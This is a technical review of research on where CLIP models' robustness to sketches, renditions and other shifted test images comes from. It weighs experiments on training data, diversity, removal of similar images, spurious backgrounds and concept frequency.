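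To test whether the contrastive loss explains CLIP's robustness, Fang and colleagues looked at models trained on ImageNet images with SimCLRv2, SwAV and other image-only methods. These methods differ a good deal, but all gave little or no effective robustness. MAE, which is not contrastive, did better than the others, though still much worse than CLIP. Fang and colleagues did not determine why MAE did better.

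These results show that contrastive training isn't enough to make a model robust. It may still be necessary, because the YFCC classifier also began with contrastive training. Training on the labels alone gave at most 5.7% accuracy on ImageNet, too low for a useful comparison. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, provide some evidence that contrastive training is unnecessary. They trained ordinary classifiers with labels found by scanning captions for class names, and these could be more robust than CLIP-type models trained on the same data.

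### Whether the results hold for stronger models

The models in these experiments were weak. OpenAI's best CLIP is about twice as accurate on ImageNet as the YFCC models, and it leads the ResNet-101 by an average of 33 points on the changed sets other than ImageNet-A. Switching from ImageNet's pictures to YFCC's added only a few points. The experiments show which change moved small models off the ImageNet line, but they did not cover the range where most of OpenAI's gain lies.

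Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, object to extrapolating from weak models to strong ones. They instead restricted the task to 100 ImageNet classes, so that models could become accurate with a few million training images. These images came from ImageNet, Google's OpenImages, LAION and YFCC, and all had both labels and captions. At the smallest dataset sizes, ordinary classifiers and CLIP-type models were about equally accurate. With at least four times as much data, the ordinary classifiers were more robust. A ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million of these images roughly matched the accuracy and robustness of a ResNet-50 CLIP model trained on 400 million images.

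This is good evidence that neither captions nor hundreds of millions of images are necessary for CLIP-like results on a limited task, but weaker evidence about the cause of CLIP's own robustness. The classifier learned 100 known classes from images chosen for them, while CLIP had to handle whatever classes a tester might name. "Robustness" here means average accuracy on the changed sets, and the ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A tests covered only 35 classes. Feuer and colleagues also trained their models with blurred, recoloured and grey copies of the images, whereas CLIP's training used only resizing and cropping. The grey copies may well help a model classify black-and-white sketches.

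In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, which uses images alone, with the same network on the same 10 million web images from DataComp. They then trained a linear probe, a single linear layer on the frozen features, to recognise ImageNet's classes. CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, and DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. Captions did help with fine distinctions, since CLIP identified 74.7% of car models and DINO only 54.1%.

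Liu and colleagues point out that the equal scores on ImageNetV2 agree with Fang and colleagues' findings, but this test was very unlikely to give any other result. A linear probe learns from ImageNet's labels, and training on those labels had already removed most of the effective robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. By the odds rule, an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP or DINO would score within a percentage point of them on ImageNetV2. The same is true of OpenAI's CLIP with a linear probe (79.5% on ImageNet and 68.9% on ImageNetV2). Sketches or paintings would have been a more demanding test, preferably without any training on ImageNet's labels.

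Outside researchers can't experiment on OpenAI's private data, but they can compare CLIP models trained on public collections. According to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023), models trained on YFCC-15M, CC, LAION or DataComp are robust to the usual changes of test set, as OpenAI's are, while models trained on ImageNet-Captions are not. The collections that produced robust models range from about 12 million to 2 billion images. All the models were trained with the same method, so contrastive training with captions does not seem to be enough by itself to make a model robust.

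Shi and colleagues' objection to using ImageNet as the only baseline also applies here, so the YFCC models' robustness is probably overstated. But the overstatement also comes from the training distribution. Web images may make a model better on changed pictures, or they may only make ImageNet a poor measure of its ability. In either case, the mix of images explains the difference better than captions or the loss do.

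### Diversity

Fang and colleagues attributed CLIP's robustness to a "more diverse training distribution". Their experiments don't establish this, because they compared one dataset with another without measuring or varying diversity. YFCC differs from ImageNet in its subjects, how often each appears, and how people chose the pictures, and any of these differences could be responsible for the robustness.

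Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, tested the effect of diversity within classes. They selected LAION images whose captions mention an ImageNet class, and varied how strictly they filtered out captions that fit the class poorly. A looser filter lets in more diverse pictures of each class. All the training sets had about 450,000 images, and models trained with looser filters were more robust, in the sense that their accuracy on a class depended less on how often it appeared in training. They measured this on ImageNet classes, so the result only indirectly supports a claim about sketches or odd camera angles. A looser filter probably also lets in more wrongly labelled pictures, so diversity was not the only thing that changed.

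The training task matters more for robustness to uneven class frequencies. CLIP compares each image only with the texts in the same batch, and a batch of 1,024 pairs from ImageNet-Captions contains only about 600 of the classes. Common classes are therefore often absent when the model learns a rare one. When Wen and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier with a random selection of classes at each step, its bias towards common classes fell by a large amount, to about that of a CLIP-type model trained on template captions. A feature of training can evidently make a model robust to uneven data without making it robust to changed test images.

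The most direct test of diversity is by Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*. They started with ImageNet-Captions, which is nearly all photographs, and added pictures from DomainNet, a dataset that shows 345 kinds of object in six styles. One training set contained only photographs. Another also contained four of the five non-photographic styles, but not the one in the test. The test used 15 classes, among them bananas, penguins and saxophones, and the model had to choose from all 345. The last column of the table gives an upper limit, from models that had also trained on pictures of those 15 classes in the test style. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

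| Style in the test | Photographs only | Photographs and four other styles | All styles, including the test's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 20.3 | 27.4 | 36.6 |
| Infographics | 11.8 | 13.6 | 18.8 |
| Paintings | 34.1 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Quick doodles | 0.8 | 4.8 | 51.5 |
| Sketches | 19.5 | 30.1 | 44.3 |

The training set with only photographs was slightly smaller, but the sets were similar enough in size that the 10.6-point gain on sketches comes almost entirely from pictures in other styles. No sketches were added, so this is the clearest evidence that a more varied mix can help with an unfamiliar kind of picture.

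But the results also depend on whether the added pictures have something in common with the test pictures. Accuracy on paintings didn't improve, perhaps because they already resemble photographs closely enough. Doodles remained almost unrecognisable, although a model could learn them well once it had seen doodles of the right objects. When Kempf and colleagues added the styles one at a time, clip art and paintings helped most with sketches, while infographics and doodles did little or slightly lowered the score.

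Adding training images in the same style as the test images can lower accuracy. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of the other 330 classes to the varied training set, accuracy on sketches of the 15 test classes fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected the model had learned to associate sketches with those 330 classes, which were also possible answers in the test. When they instead added sketches of objects that were not possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

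They also repeated the main comparison with ordinary classifiers, which, like CLIP, became more robust as the mix became more varied. CLIP was consistently more robust, and Kempf and colleagues suggest that its richer captions may be the reason. Santurkar and colleagues reported a similar result in 2022. According to Feuer and colleagues' summary, CLIP-type models adapted to new tasks were more robust than SimCLR models if the training set was large and its captions were descriptive and consistent. Language may therefore improve robustness when the images are varied, even though it had no measurable effect on ImageNet's pictures.

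The gains from added styles shrank when Kempf and colleagues replaced ImageNet-Captions with the much larger CC. Without added drawings, a model trained on CC already got 48.3% of the sketches right, and adding the four other styles raised this only to 51.2%. The added pictures were a much smaller share of this training set, which probably explains some of the difference. CC also already contains many sketches and clip-art pictures.

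## Removing test-like images from CLIP's training data

ImageNet contains almost nothing but photographs, so sketches are a new kind of image for a model trained on it. They may not be new for CLIP, because the web is full of sketches, cartoons and paintings. A high score on ImageNet-Sketch could mean that CLIP generalizes to unfamiliar kinds of images, or that it was trained on thousands of similar ones. Both explanations fit the finding that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from its training distribution.

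Nobody outside OpenAI can check CLIP's original training set, so researchers in Tübingen used LAION instead. In two experiments, they removed some of LAION's images and retrained CLIP on the rest. Removing the images closest to the test sets lowered CLIP's accuracy only slightly, but removing all drawings and paintings cut its accuracy on such pictures by more than half.

### Removing the closest matches

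Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, started from an earlier release of LAION with about 400 million image-text pairs. They first removed duplicates and near-duplicates within the collection, which left 199.8 million images and lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy only from 62.9% to 62.1%. (Both experiments use a small version of CLIP, so the scores are well below those of OpenAI's best model.)

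To measure how similar two images are, the researchers compared the images' features in an existing CLIP model, the same way CLIP compares an image with a text. Images that score high tend to share both content and style, so the closest match to a sketch of a dog is usually another sketch of a dog.

CLIP was more accurate on test images with close matches in its training data. It correctly classified about 35% of the sketches whose closest match had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-copy. That alone is weak evidence that the matches helped, since common subjects drawn in a common way may be both easier to recognise and easier to find on the web. But when Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the 50 to 150 million training images most similar to a test set, accuracy on that set fell much faster than when they removed the same number at random. Removing the 100 million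 least similar images barely reduced accuracy.

Cuts of that size remove much more than the test set's close relatives, so the main experiment used a narrower rule. For each test image t, let m(t) be its similarity to the closest image in ImageNet's training set. The rule removes a LAION image x if

s(t, x) > m(t)

for any t in the test set, where s is the similarity. What remains of LAION has no image closer to a given sketch than ImageNet's own closest image. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also added ImageNet's training images to LAION, with captions such as "a photo of a dog", so that the closest match would be equally close in both training sets.

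They applied the rule to each test set separately and trained a new model each time. The second column shows how many test images had a closer match in the deduplicated LAION than in ImageNet:

| Test set | Closer match in LAION | Images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 14.9% | 377,340 | 68.7% | 68.6% |
| ImageNetV2 | 35.5% | 274,325 | 59.7% | 59.8% |
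| ImageNet-A | 45.5% | 138,852 | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| ObjectNet | 61.6% | 266,025 | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 86.7% | 5,735,749 | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 97.5% | 8,342,783 | 50.2% | 44.8% |

LAION contains many images that resemble the sketches and renditions more closely than anything in ImageNet does. Of the 50,889 test sketches, 1,553 had a near-duplicate in the original LAION release, compared with 18 in ImageNet. Yet accuracy fell by only 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.4 on ImageNet-R when all the images closer than ImageNet's were removed. Applying the same rule to all six test sets at once removed 12.4 million images and gave accuracies of 44.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 67.9% on ImageNet-R.

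Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated that an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP would get about 14% of the sketches right. CLIP's advantage over such a model was therefore about 36 percentage points before the removal and 31 after it. The researchers concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's robustness, and that CLIP learns more general features from LAION's size and diversity.

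The similarity measure itself uses a CLIP model, so it may miss likenesses that CLIP handles badly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked it against a larger CLIP model and found that the two models' similarity scores correlated strongly (0.80 to 0.93, depending on the test set), but the larger model could miss the same likenesses.

A bigger problem is that the rule equalises only the closest match. After the removal, LAION still had about 8.9 million images within 10% of the similarity limit for at least one test sketch, while ImageNet had 131,000. A model can presumably learn more about sketches from millions of fairly similar images than from far fewer.

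### Sorting LAION into photographs and renditions

In 2023 the researchers decided against removing every sketch from LAION because that would have required a nearly perfect classifier. They also weren't sure what should count as a sketch, for example whether to include a tattoo or a small drawing on a photographed object.

A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by setting the doubtful cases aside. One author labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Images with fine textures counted as natural, including realistic computer graphics as well as photographs, and those with flat or simplified textures counted as renditions. A tattoo on a clearly visible arm was ambiguous. Two colleagues then relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote agreed with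 the original label 93% of the time.

The researchers trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images, used 3,000 to adjust them and kept 3,000 for a final check. They compared four methods, all based on an existing CLIP model, and chose one classifier for photographs and another for renditions. They made both strict enough that 98% of the images each one selected from the adjustment set were correct. In the final check, 95% of the images selected as photographs and 98% of those selected as renditions were correct. Because they were so strict, the classifiers missed more than half of the images they were meant to select.

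The filtering produced two training sets, LAION-Natural with 56.7 million images and LAION-Rendition with 15.7 million. The other 64% of the deduplicated LAION went into neither. With ordinary thresholds, the classifiers labeled about 61% of LAION as photographs and 14% as renditions, compared with 89% and 1% for ImageNet.

LAION-Natural probably contains some renditions. If 2% of it were wrongly sorted, it would contain about a million images that aren't plain photographs. Any renditions among them would help a model on the rendition tests, so the experiment is more likely to understate the effect of removing renditions than to exaggerate it.

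The test sets also mixed photographs with renditions. In a sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, 859 were renditions, 22 were photographs and 119 were ambiguous. DomainNet's supposed photographs included 111 renditions in 1,000. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore ran the same classifiers over the test sets and kept only the images that clearly belonged. This cut ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847 and ImageNet-Sketch from 50,889 to 34,564. The cleaned sets favour the clearest examples of each kind, so scores on them aren't directly comparable with scores on the originals.

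### CLIP trained only on photographs

The researchers trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and on random subsets of it as small as 4 million images. For each of these models, they trained another on an equally large random sample of the deduplicated LAION, which includes renditions. On the cleaned photograph tests, the photograph-only models did about as well as the others or better. On most of the cleaned rendition tests, they reached only about 40% of the others' accuracy. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million images, so there was no sign that more photographs would close the gap.

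A random sample of LAION differs from LAION-Natural in more than its renditions, since it also contains all the ambiguous images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore built mixtures in which they replaced 13 or 16 million of LAION-Natural's photographs with images from LAION-Rendition. All four training sets below have about 57 million images. The photograph score is an average over five test sets and the rendition score an average over seven, drawn from the ImageNet family and DomainNet:

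| Training set | Photographs, original tests | Renditions, original tests | Photographs, cleaned tests | Renditions, cleaned tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Mixture with 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Mixture with 16 million renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% | 37.0% | 39.6% |

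Replacing 16 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on the cleaned rendition tests from 17.8% to 42.1% and lowered accuracy on photographs by about one point. The original tests somewhat overstate the photograph-only model's accuracy on renditions, probably because some of their supposed renditions are photographs.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control which objects appear in the two collections. LAION-Rendition might show more of the objects in the tests, which would also raise the score. But then accuracy on photographs of those objects should probably have risen too, and it didn't.

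The photograph-only model still did far better than guessing, which would score at most 0.5% on these tests. Some of what it learned from photographs carries over to drawings, but the same is true of ordinary ImageNet models. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the photograph-only model's effective robustness was much closer to that of ImageNet models than to that of CLIP trained on all of LAION.

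On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, by contrast, the photograph-only model was as robust as the usual CLIP. CLIP's robustness to odd angles and backgrounds therefore doesn't depend on having seen drawings, though it may depend on having seen other photographs of that kind. Nobody has sorted LAION by camera angle, which would be hard because the images in sets like ImageNet-A have no common style that a classifier could pick out. The 2023 experiment removed the closest matches to ObjectNet with almost no loss in performance, but it left all the less similar photographs of objects at odd angles.

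Photographs and renditions also help each other to some extent. When the researchers added renditions to training sets of photographs, the sets with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on the rendition tests. But a small number of renditions improved accuracy on those tests more than a much larger number of extra photographs did. A mix therefore suits a model meant for both kinds of picture, though the paper is inconsistent about the best ratio. Its text recommends one to three photographs per rendition, while a figure caption gives one to three renditions per photograph.

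### Why the two results differ

The explanation is that the 2023 rule left roughly three quarters of the clear renditions in the training set. After the rule had removed close matches to all six test sets, Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their strict classifiers over the remaining images and found that 6.4% were renditions. That is about 12 million images, compared with 15.7 million before the removal.

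If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the 2023 rule removed the sketches that most resembled it, but LAION still contained sketches of cats and chairs, and probably some less similar sketches of dogs. A model could learn from these how a sketch changes the look of an object, and learn from photographs what dogs look like. LAION-Natural contains almost no sketches, and accuracy drops sharply when a model is trained on it.

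So CLIP needs training images in the same style as the test images, but they don't have to be near-copies. The 2023 and 2024 measurements don't conflict, although the 2024 paper describes its result as a direct challenge to the 2023 one. The 2023 paper had itself pointed out that sketches of other animals and objects remained in the training data. The later experiment does undermine the conclusion that the size and diversity of CLIP's training data gave it features general enough for unfamiliar kinds of picture. CLIP did not acquire such features when trained on tens of millions of varied photographs and hardly any drawings.

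One of CLIP's best-known results is its 51-point lead over a ResNet-101 on ImageNet-R, but the ResNet had learned almost entirely from photographs, while OpenAI's CLIP had presumably seen many paintings and cartoons. The test therefore measures how well the ResNet handles unfamiliar styles, whereas for CLIP it measures accuracy on new examples of familiar ones. CLIP does generalise beyond its training images, and it seems able to recognise objects in styles in which it has rarely or never seen those objects. The evidence that it generalises to new styles is much weaker, at least where the new style is as different from the training images as a drawing is from a photograph.

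The photograph-only models had at most 57 million training images, while OpenAI's CLIP had 400 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger training sets because the gap was so stable over a fourteenfold range of sizes. Their expectation is reasonable, but it is an extrapolation.

### New combinations of object and style

If CLIP recognises a sketch of a dog by combining what it has learned about dogs with what it has learned about sketches, it should recognise one even when its training data contains no sketches of dogs. The LAION experiments can't test that, because nobody knows exactly which objects LAION shows in which styles. Kempf and colleagues could, because they chose the styles and objects in their DomainNet training images. They distinguish domain generalization (recognising objects in a style missing from the training data) from compositional generalization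 (recognising an object in a style when the training data contains both, but never together).

Sketches of other objects helped only if those objects were not possible answers in the test, whether the rest of the training set was varied or only photographs. When the rest was photographs, adding sketches of the 330 other possible answers left accuracy on the test sketches almost unchanged (19.2%, against 19.5% without them), while adding sketches of objects that were not possible answers raised it to 27.1%. Adding the four other styles as well closed about 70% of the gap between a model trained only on photographs and one also trained on sketches of the test objects.

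Kempf and colleagues suggest that the same ability explains the 2023 result. The pruned LAION resembled their best case because it still contained many styles and plenty of sketches. They add that other factors could have contributed. For example, the 2023 rule removed only sketches that were closer to a test image than anything in ImageNet was, so CLIP may have learned some of the combinations directly from the remaining sketches of test objects.

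The ability failed almost completely on DomainNet's quick doodles, which consist of a few lines. A model that had seen doodles of the other 330 objects recognised 50.7% of new doodles of those objects, but only 1.7% of doodles of the 15 test objects. Kempf and colleagues first suspected the captions, because half of them named the style, which might have led the model to treat doodles as a separate category. Removing the style words brought the model's final features for doodles closer to those for other pictures, but accuracy on doodles of the test objects fell to 0.7%.

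Kempf and colleagues then identified, for each object and style, the artificial neurons that contributed most to the model's answer and the connections between them. The groups of neurons for doodles were less similar to those for other styles (0.218 on average) than the groups for other styles were to each other (0.268). The model seems to have learned doodles largely as a separate subject, so that its training on photographs of bananas did not help it recognize a doodle of one. This fits the failure well, but it is a correlation, and the study did not show that more sharing inside the network would have fixed the problem.

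They also measured how many examples it takes to close the remaining gap. They added between 5% and 100% of the available pictures of the test objects in the test style, while keeping the training set the same size. For every style except doodles, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of pictures added. A few examples were therefore not enough for CLIP to generalize to the rest of the style, even for clip art and sketches, where it already combined styles and objects fairly well.

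*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* examines combinations of objects rather than styles. It tests CLIP on images of objects that never appear together in its training data. How often the individual objects appear in that data accurately predicted CLIP's performance, so its accuracy on new combinations still seems to depend on what it was trained on and how often.

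## Where web-trained models still fail, and what more data changes

Researchers designed most standard robustness tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet models, such as their trouble with drawings. High scores on these tests don't show how well CLIP does on pictures that are rare on the web, or that go against patterns common in web images.

### Handwritten digits

The CLIP paper reported one of the clearest failures. MNIST is an old dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits, and good models get more than 99% of them right. The best CLIP model got 88.4% zero-shot. A linear classifier working directly on the pixel values, which is about the simplest method there is, got 92.5%, though it had the advantage of training on MNIST's labelled images.

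Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images resembling MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix neural networks' tendency to fail on unfamiliar data. It gets around the problem by training on so many kinds of images that nearly everything is familiar, but this approach can easily fail, as MNIST shows.

CLIP's image network could tell the handwritten digits apart, since a linear probe on its features reached 99.2%, but CLIP did not reliably link a handwritten seven to the text for "seven". The rarity of handwritten digits on the web may not fully explain this failure, because CLIP also got only 51.0% on SVHN, a set of digits from photographs of house numbers, which can hardly be as rare. It got 90.0% on IIIT5K, a set of cropped pictures of words. Perhaps captions often repeat the words in a picture but rarely give a house number.

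### Animals on unusual backgrounds

If most web pictures of polar bears show snow, then snow helps a model pick the right caption, and a bear on grass may confuse it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test set called CounterAnimal to measure this effect. (A spurious feature is one that usually accompanies an object without being part of it.)

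They downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and removed the mislabelled and unclear ones. They labelled the backgrounds by hand as snow, water, sky, grass and so on, and ran a small CLIP model over the photographs. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy on it varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal they kept, they put photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate into an easy group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate into a hard group. The final set covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

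The small model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. The table gives results for this model and some others, all of which chose from ImageNet's 1,000 class names. B, L and bigG stand for increasingly large networks, and the number after the slash is the width in pixels of the patches the network divides an image into.

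| Model | Training data | Easy group | Hard group | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to build the test) | LAION, 400 million pairs | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's private data | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
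| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Wang and colleagues chose the photographs using the same model that lost 30 points, so its drop exaggerates the problem. But every other CLIP model they tested also lost between 9 and 24 points.

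ImageNet models lost between 8 and 20 points from the easy photographs to the hard ones. When matched with CLIP models on easy-group accuracy, they mostly did a little better on the hard group. For instance, the ImageNet ViT-B/16 and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 both got about 85% of the easy photographs right, but the ImageNet model scored almost 5 points higher on the hard ones. CLIP usually ranks higher, and this lead is small next to its 40-point lead on ObjectNet. The ImageNet models also had the advantage of training on labelled photographs of these same animals, and the backgrounds had not been selected for being hard for them.

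More data of the same kind hardly helped. Going from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs reduced the drop on CounterAnimal by about 1 point for the ViT-B/16 and 1.6 points for the ViT-L/14. Larger networks and filtered data both helped much more. The ViT-L/14's drop was 16.0 points when trained on LAION and 9.4 when trained on DataComp. But DataComp was filtered to keep only images that resemble ImageNet's, and CounterAnimal takes its animals from ImageNet's classes, so the filter may suit this test unusually well.

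Wang and colleagues also proved, for a simplified linear model, that CLIP's training method doesn't prevent reliance on the background. Each image in their model has one feature for the animal and one for the background. If the background almost always agrees with the label during training, and its feature is strong enough, CLIP makes many errors on images where the two disagree. This happens because the training rewards only matching images to their captions, and the background helps with that. In an experiment, they adapted CLIP to pictures of nine kinds of object, each usually shown on a particular colour. When the colours changed, models adapted with CLIP's contrastive method did no better than models adapted with ordinary labels.

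### Whether the background is to blame

CounterAnimal's hard photographs may be hard for reasons other than their backgrounds. A vulture against the sky usually has its wings spread, while one in a tree has them folded and may sit behind a branch.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to find which part of the image led to each of CLIP's mistakes. Their method groups similar patches of an image, hides one group at a time from the model, and measures how much the match with the predicted class weakens. They counted a mistake as background-driven if the important patches lay mostly outside the animal. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those mistakes were background-driven. By this count, backgrounds explain about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. About 60% of the mistakes were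 confusions between similar classes, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

That count is probably too low. A background can decide the choice between two similar cats even when the model relies mainly on the cat, and the method would then attribute the error to the cat. Agarwal and colleagues also used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 new settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with almost no loss for some classes and more than 50 points for others. Flaws in the edited pictures may account for part of the drop, but backgrounds very likely matter too.

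*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) describes a more direct check, which isolates the object from its surroundings before CLIP classifies it. The gap between CounterAnimal's groups stayed at about 10 points for one strong CLIP model and 6 for another, with or without this isolation, so backgrounds can't be the only cause of the gap for those models.

CLIP's results are more mixed on photographs that were not chosen for the errors CLIP makes. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 other models on ImageNet's own test photographs, which other researchers had labelled by factors such as pose, size and background. For a given overall accuracy, CLIP models did better on six of the ten factors, including colour, shape, texture and unusually large or small objects. They did worse on poses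 and partly visible objects, and about the same on backgrounds. The pose result is surprising given CLIP's large lead on ObjectNet. CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION images all followed the same trend, so a larger sample of LAION did not change which factors were difficult for the models.

CLIP also has weaknesses that come from its use of text. *From What to How* (2025) reports more than 220 failure cases, which involve ambiguous class names such as "crane", compound names such as "Egyptian cat", writing inside pictures, and accidental visual associations. CLIP was less prone than linear classifiers to errors from accidental associations, but much more prone to errors from ambiguous names and writing inside pictures. Larger versions did better overall.

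### Distortions that are rare on the web

ImageNet-C, a standard test of synthetic shifts, adds noise, blur, simulated weather and digital faults to ImageNet photographs. These distortions were new to models trained only on clean photographs, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that web-trained models have seen them before, because the web contains plenty of blurred and badly compressed pictures. Li and colleagues easily found examples in LAION by searching for the names of the distortions.

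They designed six distortions that should be much rarer:

- Mosaic: small pictures of matching colour replace the tiles of the image.
- Glitched: strips of the image and its colours shift sideways, as in a damaged file.
- Vertical lines: bent line segments replace the whole image.
- Geometric shapes: circles, stars and squares cover the object.
- Stickers: patches of other images cover it.
- Luminance checkerboard: alternate squares become much lighter or darker.

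LAION-C has five strengths of each distortion and 16 broad classes of image, such as dog, boat and chair. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, it is further from LAION (about 70) than ImageNet-C is (about 40).

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best model far outperformed the best person on stickers, shapes and the checkerboard. The two performed about equally on the other three distortions, though people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had done much better than models on similar tests.

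This is evidence against generalizing from MNIST, since the best models coped with distortions they had probably never seen. But web data may not be the reason, because many of the tested models had also trained on ImageNet's labels, and LAION-C consists of distorted ImageNet photographs. The models also seem to work differently from people. Agreement between models and people on which pictures they got wrong scored between 0 and 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 means mistakes on exactly the same pictures. Li and colleagues suspect that the models also use pixels from the background.

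Even so, unfamiliar distortions greatly reduced accuracy. One large model, trained on 2 billion LAION pairs and then on ImageNet, classified 99.8% of the undistorted pictures correctly but averaged 57% over the six distortions. After further training on about 336,000 pictures with these distortions, it averaged 88%. Most of the distorted pictures therefore contained enough information to be classified, but the model needed examples to learn to use that information.

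### How often a concept appears

A model may also have seen too few examples of the object itself. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how CLIP's accuracy on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in its training data. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly names of objects, from 27 test datasets and counted the training pairs that contained each concept in both the caption and the image. They searched the captions for the concept and used an automatic tagger to detect it in the images.

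They did this for CLIP models trained on four collections, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million pairs. Average accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of matching pairs, and a and b depend on the model and the test. Suppose a model gets 40% right on concepts with 1,000 pairs and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase. It would get 50% with 10,000 pairs, 60% with 100,000 and 70% with a million. Going from 50% to 60% takes 90,000 more pairs, and going from 60% to 70% takes another 900,000. Doubling the number of pairs adds about 3 points (10 × log₁₀ 2), whether that means 1,000 new pairs or a million. The line has to flatten eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

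Models might do well on frequent concepts only because the training data contains near-copies of the test images. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues took a LAION collection of 200 million images and removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets. Accuracy fell, but the log-linear relationship between concept frequency and accuracy remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million computer-generated image-text pairs with a very different mix of concepts.

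However, the relation comes from comparing different concepts, and rare ones may be harder for other reasons. A worm snake is both rarer on the web than a dog and easier to confuse with its relatives. The experiments did not add pictures of one concept and measure the gain, so the relation may overstate or understate how much extra pictures would help.

Wen and colleagues' findings are more favourable to web training. They found that CLIP depended less on class frequency than ordinary classifiers did, and that this dependence weakened further as the training set grew. Some dependence remains, so the result is consistent with the straight line, but it suggests that rarity gradually harms performance less as scale increases.

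In every dataset studied, more than two thirds of concepts had almost negligible counts relative to the dataset's size. Concepts that were rare in one dataset also tended to be rare in the others, with correlations between concept frequencies ranging from 0.63 to 0.97. Merging several web datasets therefore fills fewer gaps than their different sources might suggest.

Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 test pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog and the tropical kingbird, and called the set "Let It Wag!". The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on this set than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for the most capable models.

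### One hundred billion pairs

If rare things need far more data, the obvious remedy is to collect more. For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues gathered 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, ten times as many as in the largest earlier collection they knew of. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter by quality or language.

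They compared this collection with random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from it. Every model in the comparison processed 100 billion examples in total, so a model with the smallest sample saw each pair 100 times. The amount of computation was the same, and only the number of different pairs changed. These are the error rates of the largest model, a relative of CLIP called SigLIP, in percent:

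| Task | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 29.6 | 25.6 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-100, zero-shot | 23.5 | 19.8 | 21.4 |
| COCO, finding an image's caption | 48.6 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| Dollar Street, guessing where a photo comes from | 64.6 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
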